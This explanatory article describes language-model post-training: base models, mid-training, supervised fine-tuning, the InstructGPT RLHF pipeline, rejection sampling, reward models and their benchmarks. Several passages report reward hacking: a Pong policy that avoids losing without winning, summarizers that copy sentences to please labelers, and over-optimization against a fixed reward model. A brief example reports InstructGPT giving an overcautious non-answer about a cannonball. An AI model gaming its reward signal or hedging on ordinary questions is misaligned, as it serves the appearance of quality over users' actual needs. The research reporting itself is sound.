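# How language models are post-trained: the stages of RLHF, the role of reward models, and what is finally deployed

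## What is post-training, and what does it start from?

Post-training is the later part of a language model's training, which turns a network that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, works through problems and uses tools. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the developer converts their judgements into a reward that trains the model. Developers now combine RLHF with several other methods. All these methods start from a network that already predicts text very well.

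### What a language model computes

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a text as input and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character, and the full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft introduced in June 2026, has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). Each run therefore produces 200,019 probabilities that add up to 1.

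A model's architecture and weights together determine the function. The architecture, today almost always a form of the Transformer, specifies the calculations and their order. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. Microsoft's network has 962 billion weights and uses about 35 billion of them to process each token. Training a model means changing its weights. Once they stop changing, the same text gives the same probabilities every time, apart from small rounding effects.

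One run of the function covers only the next token. To produce a whole answer, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

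Here θ stands for the weights, and the vertical bar means "given". If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.36. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question even though its weights haven't changed.

### Pretraining and the base model

Pretraining takes a network with random weights and fits it to a large body of text. At each position, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

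Developers can train on enormous amounts of text because the answers are already in the text and nobody has to label it. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes that developers usually use between 5 trillion and more than 50 trillion tokens, selected from 10 to 20 times as much raw material. Microsoft, for example, used 30 trillion tokens.

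The result is a base model. It holds a great deal of information about language, facts and computer code, but it continues a text instead of replying to it as an assistant would. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Lambert's *RLHF Book* illustrates this with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" An assistant would answer that the capital is Paris. A base model might instead continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and then Italy, which is a reasonable prediction because many documents contain quizzes.

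Recorded outputs show a milder form of the same behavior. Lambert gave two models the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both named George W. Bush, but only the post-trained model responded as if it had been asked a question. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continued past the name to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, answered in a full sentence, added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

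OpenAI met this problem with GPT-3, its 2020 base model. Users could get useful work from it with carefully written prompts, but OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that the company had trained it to predict the next word of internet text rather than to safely do what a user wants.

Some of the assistant's character seems to be present in the base model already. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of two post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that is associated with behaving as an assistant. The researchers then pushed the corresponding base models along that direction. Because base models do not take turns in a conversation, the researchers gave them the first words of a self-description to complete. The pushed models described helpful kinds of people more often and mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose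 less often. The researchers infer that post-training mainly builds on helpful human characters from the pretraining text and adds other associations later, such as being an AI. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two models.

### Mid-training

Many developers now add a phase called mid-training between pretraining and post-training, largely to prepare the model for post-training. Mid-training is shorter than pretraining and uses more selective data, typically with a larger share of mathematics, code and science. It can also prepare the model for longer texts. Microsoft, for example, mid-trained a model on 3.55 trillion tokens, with more weight on mathematics, science and coding, and increased the longest text the model can take in to 256,000 tokens. The study *PRISM* tested mid-training data mixtures on several models and reports gains of up to 30 points in mathematics and up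 to 10 in coding. It also found that reinforcement learning worked better and more stably after mid-training.

The term "midtraining" has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes before defining it as "any intermediate phase" between two training stages. Its origin is also unclear. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the word first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, but a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Blog post of April2024*, quotes a company post from April 2024 that already uses it.

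The meaning of "base model" depends on whether mid-training counts as part of pretraining. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test base models, treats mid-training as the second half of pretraining, so a network that has been through both halves is still a base model. Microsoft uses the term the same way, and this is the more convenient convention.

The border between mid-training and post-training is blurred. Mid-training data now often include reasoning traces, texts that work through a problem step by step, and Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, notes a strong overlap with the first stage of post-training. Lambert doubts whether a "true base model", one with hardly any ability to reason in steps, still exists. Microsoft's model comes fairly close. The company used no text from language models in pretraining, tried to filter out AI-written pages, and began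 reinforcement learning on a model that had not been trained on reasoning traces. Even so, it had chosen the mid-training data with reasoning in mind. "Base model" is therefore best understood as the name of a point in the process, and a model at that point may have been trained on more than ordinary web text.

### Post-training and supervised fine-tuning

Post-training is all the training after this point that shapes the model for use. Lambert traces the term to OpenAI and says its first prominent public use came with the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The abstract of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model "pre-trained to predict the next token in a document" and then made more factual and better behaved by a "post-training alignment process".

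For a time, many researchers saw post-training as a minor finishing step, and some evidence supported this view. On multiple-choice exams, the GPT-4 base model did as well on average as the version after RLHF, so OpenAI concluded that exam ability came mainly from pretraining. Post-training InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier assistant model, had used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

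The proportions have since changed. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, which the American company Reflection AI released in October 2026, the figure is more than 170%. GPU-hours exaggerate the shift somewhat, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text and performs fewer calculations per hour. Researchers still disagree about whether the extra training teaches new abilities or mostly draws out what the base model could already do.

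The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts together with good answers, which people or other models have written, and trains the model to imitate the answers token by token. The loss is:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

In this formula, *x* is a prompt, *y* is the example answer, which has *n* tokens, and *D* is the set of examples. *P* with the subscript θ is again the probability that the model gives. For each token in the example answer, the software takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. It adds up these logarithms over all tokens and all examples and reverses the sign, so the loss falls as the example answers become more probable.

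This training uses the same loss as pretraining but on different data, and the software normally leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions. The examples follow a fixed layout, called the chat template, in which special markers show who is speaking and where each turn ends. The model learns when to stop from the end-of-turn markers.

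Developers change the weights more gently in post-training than in pretraining, to keep what the model has already learned. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak learning rate was thirty times smaller in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than in pretraining. The model's behavior can still change quickly. In an exercise from the RLHF Book, a base model with one billion weights at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers that end properly.

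### Prompts, policies, rollouts and rewards

SFT needs somebody to supply the right answer, and it trains the model to copy that answer even if a better one was possible. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning makes use of such judgements.

The prompt is the text the model receives. The policy is the language model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here each action is the choice of a token. A rollout is one answer the policy produces during training, or one whole sequence of actions if the task involves tools. The reward is a number that rates the rollout. It may come from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, or from a direct check such as running a program's tests. An algorithm then changes the weights so that rollouts with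 high rewards become more likely. The model therefore trains on text it generated itself, unlike in SFT, where the text comes from elsewhere.

A policy that trains for reward alone can drift a long way from the model it started as. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy, the reference model, and measure how far the policy has moved from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions* gives for two probability distributions *P* and *Q* as:

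$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{x}P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose only two answers are possible. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the first answer contributes 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.376, and the second contributes 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about −0.183. The divergence is the sum of these, about 0.19. If the policy had not changed, the divergence would be zero.

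KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The same example gives about 0.22 when measured from the reference model's side, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although people often call it one. In practice nobody can list every possible answer, so the software estimates the divergence from rollouts sampled from the policy. For each rollout, it subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, and then it averages the differences.

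### Training components, the deployed model and the deployed system

The reference model in this example is a training component, meaning a network or program used only to shape the weights. A reward model is normally one too. The deployed model is the finished set of weights, with its architecture, that generates the answers users read. The deployed system is everything that runs when a user sends a request, including the deployed model, the interface and any filters or tools around it.

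Both law and research distinguish AI models from AI systems. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act states that models need further components, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed definitions from regulators, standards bodies and academic papers and found the boundary unclear in many of them. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, and that a system adds other parts, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

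In one of their cases, the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data used to train the model behind it. OpenAI added disclosures and the service returned. This changed the system, but any personal data the weights had absorbed may have remained in them.

People who dispute whether an assistant is "one network or several" often confuse the components used in training, the deployed model, and the deployed system. Microsoft, for instance, trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined their abilities into a single model. Even when training produces a single model, several networks may run when a user sends a request, because a product may place separate classifiers or other models around the one that writes the answer.

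## What are the stages of the classic RLHF pipeline?

The classic RLHF pipeline has three stages. The developer trains a base model to imitate example answers, then trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, and finally uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

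Developers no longer use the plain three-stage version, but many later recipes are variations on it. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting a model's training data, describes modern recipes as typically combining SFT, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### The precursors, 2017 to 2020

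The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from human judgments instead. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a robot or game and picked the better clip. One network learned a reward that predicted their choices, and a second network, the policy, learned to act in ways that earned a high predicted reward. People judged less than 1% of the policy's behavior. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons they made themselves.

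They also found that they had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. In one test, the researchers replaced the human judge with a program that knew the game's true score, and used only comparisons from the beginning of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The reward network had learned only from early play, so it captured just part of the real goal.

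Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. To keep the text natural, they subtracted from the reward a KL penalty, which grows as the policy departs from the original model. For simple matters of style, 5,000 human choices were enough. When the task was to continue a story with vivid description, people preferred the trained model's text to the original's 86% of the time.

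Summaries went less well. After 60,000 human choices, the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copied sentences are usually accurate and easy for a hurried labeler to check, so the labelers rated these summaries above human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues had gathered judgements continuously while the policy trained, which made it hard to notice such problems in time. They recommended working in batches: collecting comparisons, training the reward model, freezing it, training the policy, and repeating.

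They also tried to build the reward model and the policy as a single network with two outputs, but could not make it work. The shared network overfitted the reward model's data, which had at most 60,000 examples, compared with two million rollouts for the policy.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed the advice about batches. They started reinforcement learning from a model already trained to imitate human summaries and supervised the labelers much more closely, with detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

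People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with RLHF, to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate. Among models with 6.7 billion weights, longer summaries explained about a third of the advantage over imitation alone. The study also found that when policies were trained harder against the same reward model, their summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model gave high scores to summaries that people disliked.

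### InstructGPT's three stages

By 2020 the main parts of the pipeline existed, but only for narrow tasks. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to almost anything a customer might type. They hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, to write and rank answers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models in OpenAI's test interface. The contractors had to write the first prompts themselves, because customers seldom gave instructions to plain GPT-3. OpenAI trained the assistant in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights.

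| Stage | What goes in | Network trained | What comes out | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 prompts with example answers | GPT-3 | A model that imitates the examples | Becomes the policy's starting point and the reference model |
| 2. Reward modeling | 33,207 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked answers | A separate network with 6 billion weights | The reward model | Scores rollouts in stage 3, then drops out |
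| 3. Reinforcement learning | 31,144 prompts without answers | The policy | InstructGPT | Answers users |

In the first stage, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the example answers for 16 passes. The model's predictions on held-out examples began to get worse after the first pass, which is normally a reason to stop, but OpenAI continued because people's ratings of its answers kept improving. The third stage started from a slightly different version, trained for only two passes over the examples with some pretraining text mixed in.

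In the second stage, labelers ranked several answers to the same prompt, most of them written by models from the first stage. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because *K* ranked answers contain *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model is a language model whose last layer OpenAI replaced so that it outputs one number for a whole answer instead of probabilities for the next token. OpenAI used a single reward model with 6 billion weights for all three sizes of assistant, since a larger one needed more compute and could be unstable in training. The rankings affect the assistant only through the reward model's scores, and the assistant is never trained to imitate the ranked answers.

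The third stage needs no new human labels. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm PPO adjusts the policy's weights. OpenAI's run covered 256,000 rollouts, using each prompt about eight times. A KL penalty held the policy close to the reference model. The policy still lost some ability on public tests such as reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reduced but did not eliminate these losses by also training on pretraining text during this stage.

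This last stage uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which predicts the expected reward and serves as a baseline. For the largest InstructGPT, the finished assistant has 175 billion weights, but this stage used about 362 billion: 175 billion each for the policy and the reference model, and 6 billion each for the reward model and the value model.

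### Three stages, one assistant

The three stages of the classic RLHF pipeline produce one model for deployment, though some descriptions can suggest that three networks work together in the product. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), for example, calls InstructGPT's reward model a "censor" model that helps "guide text generation" and further fine-tune the assistant. A reader could take this to mean that a second network inspects each answer before the user sees it.

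The first and third stages train the same network, the policy, which starts the third stage with the weights from supervised fine-tuning and ends it as InstructGPT. The reward model is the only separate network the three stages produce, and it influences answers by changing the policy's weights during training. Ouyang and colleagues use the name InstructGPT for the finished policy alone. They do not state what OpenAI did with the other networks, so we can only infer that these played no part in answering users. The inference is safe as a description of the method, because the policy can generate text without them. A developer may still keep the reward model for other purposes, such as choosing between saved versions of a model.

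A developer can also choose to run a reward model when users ask questions, though the training stages do not require it. Anthropic did this while collecting data for its assistant, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For some conversations, the deployed system used two networks, each with 52 billion weights. A language model wrote several answers, usually 16, and a reward model, which the researchers call a preference model, selected from them. Workers waited longer for answers, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate.

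### What people thought of the answers

Labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, which has 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They chose the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The original prompts came from people using instruction-following models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, also preferred InstructGPT about as often, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the tastes of the original 40 labelers.

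The comparison measures how useful people found the answers, not how much the model knows. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models were more truthful than GPT-3, but the smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. On tasks where the answer should rely only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

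Some faults probably came from the feedback. One prompt asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The largest model replied that nobody could predict this accurately, then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers rewarded cautious answers, partly because their instructions encouraged caution. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeler.

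### From one pass to repeated rounds

InstructGPT was trained in close to a single pass through the pipeline, but Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a developer can repeat the second and third stages. Repeating them helps because a reward model learns from the answers of an early, fairly weak model. As *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, the reward model's scores become less reliable once the policy produces much better answers, which is a milder form of the Pong problem. New comparisons of those better answers can correct the reward model, but collecting them takes time and money.

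Bai and colleagues routinely repeated data collection and training. They skipped supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and began with a model that Anthropic had trained to act as if its prompt always contained sample conversations with a good assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and, at each turn, chose between two answers. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and then used it to train a policy. Crowdworkers then chatted with the new policy, and Anthropic added their choices to the earlier data for the next round.

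This went on for about five weeks, with new models roughly every week, and produced 22,000 additional comparisons. In each round, Anthropic trained a new reward model and policy on the enlarged data instead of continuing to train the old ones. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, Anthropic often had crowdworkers talk to several versions during the same period.

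The better answers were harder to tell apart. The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the oldest data, 70% on data from the system that picked among 16 answers, and 67% on data from the repeated rounds.

To check that the gains did not come just from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons. One used about 44,000 from the original model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful for training, but it does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the second policy's comparisons came from the system that picked among 16 answers.

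### Rejection sampling and the Llama models

Developers can also train a model on the best of several answers, a method called rejection sampling. They generate many answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes these steps but notes that developers have published few details, such as which prompts to use.

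Suppose a model writes an excellent answer to a prompt one time in ten. The chance of at least one excellent answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in 10 attempts and about 96% in 30. If the reward model gives an excellent answer the highest score, fine-tuning on it makes similar answers more likely. The training step is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, except that the model itself wrote the examples.

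Meta combined rejection sampling with reinforcement learning in Llama 2 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The early rounds used rejection sampling alone. After the version named RLHF V4, Meta added PPO, starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced. In rejection sampling, one fixed version of the model writes all the answers for a round before training on them begins. PPO instead updates the weights after each batch of answers, so a slightly different model writes the next batch.

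Meta used only the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, to generate answers for rejection sampling, and trained the smaller models on the selected answers. Meta also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Llama 3 followed in July 2024 and took a simpler approach to optimization. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) counts six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, generated several answers per prompt, kept the best ones, fine-tuned the language model on them and then applied DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the latest chat model typically generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt. The best models from one round generated the answers for the next.

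Llama 3's post-training omitted InstructGPT's final stage, online reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps generating new answers as its weights change. The reward model only filtered the training data. People's judgements still shaped Llama 3 through this filter and through the preference pairs for DPO.

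## What is a reward model, and how is it trained?

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the score. A higher score means the network predicts that people are more likely to prefer the answer. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to earn high scores, and Meta used scores to pick training examples for Llama 3. This section covers scalar reward models, which compute the number directly. A generative reward model instead writes out a judgement, and software extracts a score from the text.

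### Turning a language model into a scorer

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model because judging an answer takes much of the same knowledge as writing one. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's reward model by replacing the last layer of a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, shows how little of the architecture changes. For each token, the network computes a list of 4,096 numbers. Its output layer, a grid of about 525 million weights, converts the list into one value for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, a developer replaces this grid with just 4,096 new weights. The software multiplies each number in the list by its weight and adds up the results:

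$$r_\theta(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{4096} w_i\,h_i(x,y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *h* is the list of numbers at the answer's last token, and *w* is the new weights. The software uses the last token's list because each list depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last list can reflect the whole answer. Training adjusts the new weights and normally the rest of the network too.

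A reward model's performance depends heavily on the model it is trained from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from many starting models and found that abilities from earlier training carried over. For example, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, beat some reward models ten times as large on that subject.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

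Each training example contains a prompt, the answer a labeler chose and the answer the labeler rejected. The examples don't include scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual rule in 1952. In their model, every item has a positive strength *s*, and item A beats item B with probability *s*<sub>A</sub>/(*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>). If A is three times as strong as B, it wins three times out of four.

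A network's scores can be negative, so the strength of an answer is *e* raised to the power of its score *r*. Substituting this gives:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The symbol σ denotes the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores.

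Training then looks for the weights that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. As in supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of their joint probability, which is a sum with one term per comparison:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

*D* is the set of comparisons, *y_w* is the chosen answer (the winner), and *y_l* is the rejected one (the loser).

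Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scored answer is 73%. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeler chose that answer, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeler chose the other.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
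| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The update is weighted by one minus the predicted probability that the chosen answer would be preferred. The weight is therefore 0.27 if the model correctly favored the chosen answer with a probability of 0.73, and 0.73 if it wrongly gave that answer a probability of only 0.27.

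When labelers rank *K* answers instead of comparing two, the developer splits the ranking into *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. For example, the ranking A, B, C, D gives A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D.

These pairs overlap. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each answer could appear in up to *K* − 1 separate updates. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this. It also saved computation, since the network scored each answer only once. Nine answers take nine runs of the network instead of the 72 needed to process their 36 pairs separately.

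### What a score means

A reward model's score is meaningful only relative to its scores for other answers to the same prompt. The training loss depends only on the differences between those scores, so adding 10 to all of them would leave the loss unchanged. The amount added could even vary from prompt to prompt, so an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0.

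The difference between two answers' scores reflects how often people would choose one over the other, which may not match how much better the preferred answer is. If 73% of labelers prefer A to B, the loss over many labels is lowest when A scores about 1 point higher. So a trivial flaw that everyone notices can produce a bigger gap than a serious error that most people miss.

The Bradley–Terry model also puts all answers to a prompt on one scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It can represent two groups with opposite tastes only as an average.

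### How well reward models predict people

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models could predict the preferences of labelers whose data they had not been trained on. They split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices of unseen labelers and 72.4% of the choices of labelers in the training groups. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate set of labelers agreed 77.3% of the time.

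Even a perfect reward model could not predict labelers' choices 100% of the time, because people disagree. When any two labelers agree 73% of the time, the rough limit depends on how much the comparisons vary in difficulty. If all comparisons are equally hard, each labeler picks the more popular answer about 84% of the time, and a model that always picked it would also be right about 84% of the time. If some comparisons are obvious and labelers choose at random on the rest, the limit is only 73%. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether InstructGPT's reward model was close to the best possible result or more than ten points short of it.

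In the earlier work on summaries, comparisons varied a lot in difficulty. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement rates from about 65% to about 85%, with the lowest for the least proficient labelers and the hardest comparisons, such as two summaries from the same policy. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Discarding doubtful labels generally made the reward model worse, so the noisy labels were still useful.

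Newer reward models score higher on PPE Preference, a public test based on human choices that comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). The test contains 16,038 pairs, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). A 2024 model from the Chinese company Skywork AI scored 62.2%, and its 2025 successor, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 77.3%. Both were built on Llama 3.1 8B. These scores are not comparable with InstructGPT's because the models were tested on different comparisons.

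### Skywork-Reward-V2 and its data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight open reward models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. The models used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the main change was in the data. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

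People took part only in an early stage, which ended with about a million pairs. They could use search engines and language models to check facts or run code, but had to make the final judgement themselves. The researchers trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and searched their collection for similar ones. Language models then labeled these new pairs, guided by human-labeled examples in their prompts. The researchers repeated this process eight times.

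They processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. They could keep a pair if the best reward model so far agreed with its existing label; otherwise, language models decided. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided another filter. The finished models therefore learned from both human choices and language models' imitations of them.

Checking the pairs mattered more than having many of them. In one test, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion weights to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

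Liu and colleagues also tested how the labelers' guidelines and tools affected the reward model, using data from one round of the human stage. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. When the labelers also had written guidelines for each comparison and could use outside tools, the average reached 74.2. Filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

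### RewardBench 2 and its successors

Researchers usually compare reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with answers of known quality. The first widely used one, RewardBench, contained pairs of answers, and by 2025 the leading models scored above 90%. Malik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI therefore built a harder successor, RewardBench 2, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

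The top model in the published table is the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Domain | What the reward model must do | Prompts | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Detect made-up or false statements | 475 | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | Notice whether an answer obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 160 | 66.3 |
| Math | Find the correct solution | 183 | 77.6 |
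| Safety | Tell proper from improper handling of risky requests | 450 | 96.7 |
| Focus | Find the answer that stays on the subject | 495 | 98.4 |
| Ties | Rank all correct answers above all wrong ones, without strong favorites among the correct ones | 102 | 81.2 |
| Average | | 1,865 | 84.1 |

Malik and colleagues mostly decided which answers were good by checking them, for example with a program that tests whether an answer breaks a rule, so these scores measure something other than agreement with people. A reward model can predict people's choices well and still score badly if people overlook the same mistakes it does.

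The top scores had changed little by June 2026. *Skill-RM* (2026) describes a language model that scored 85.0 by judging answers using stored criteria and tools. An experimental Skywork model had already scored 86.5 in 2025. Its training data also included pairs that Liu and colleagues had discarded and then reused with the labels reversed.

Several newer benchmarks deal with differences between people. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four answers in different styles for each task, then rewrote the prompt four times so that each version clearly called for one style, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation of it for teenagers at a safety workshop. Reward models often missed what the user wanted even when the prompt stated it. The best of the 24 tested, another Skywork-Reward-V2 model, ranked 70% of pairs correctly and picked the right answer out of four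 49% of the time.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) compared answers that were similar in general quality but differed in whether they met one user's wishes. The best result in any subject area was 75.94%, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models received no information about the user in the main test, so this result understates what they could do. Adding the user's raw history made the results worse, but adding a list of wishes inferred from that history often improved them.

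Others cover particular kinds of work, such as *LegalRewardBench* (2026) for legal questions and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) for long research reports.

### Does a better benchmark score mean a better assistant?

Malik and colleagues tested this in two ways and got different results. In the easier test, a fixed language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and a reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of the picked answers (0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relation). This is unsurprising, since both tasks require picking the best answer from a set.

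The other test used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training, and training it with DPO instead of PPO raised the average to 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same result as DPO, so once a reward model was reasonably good, further gains on the benchmark made little difference to the policy's performance.

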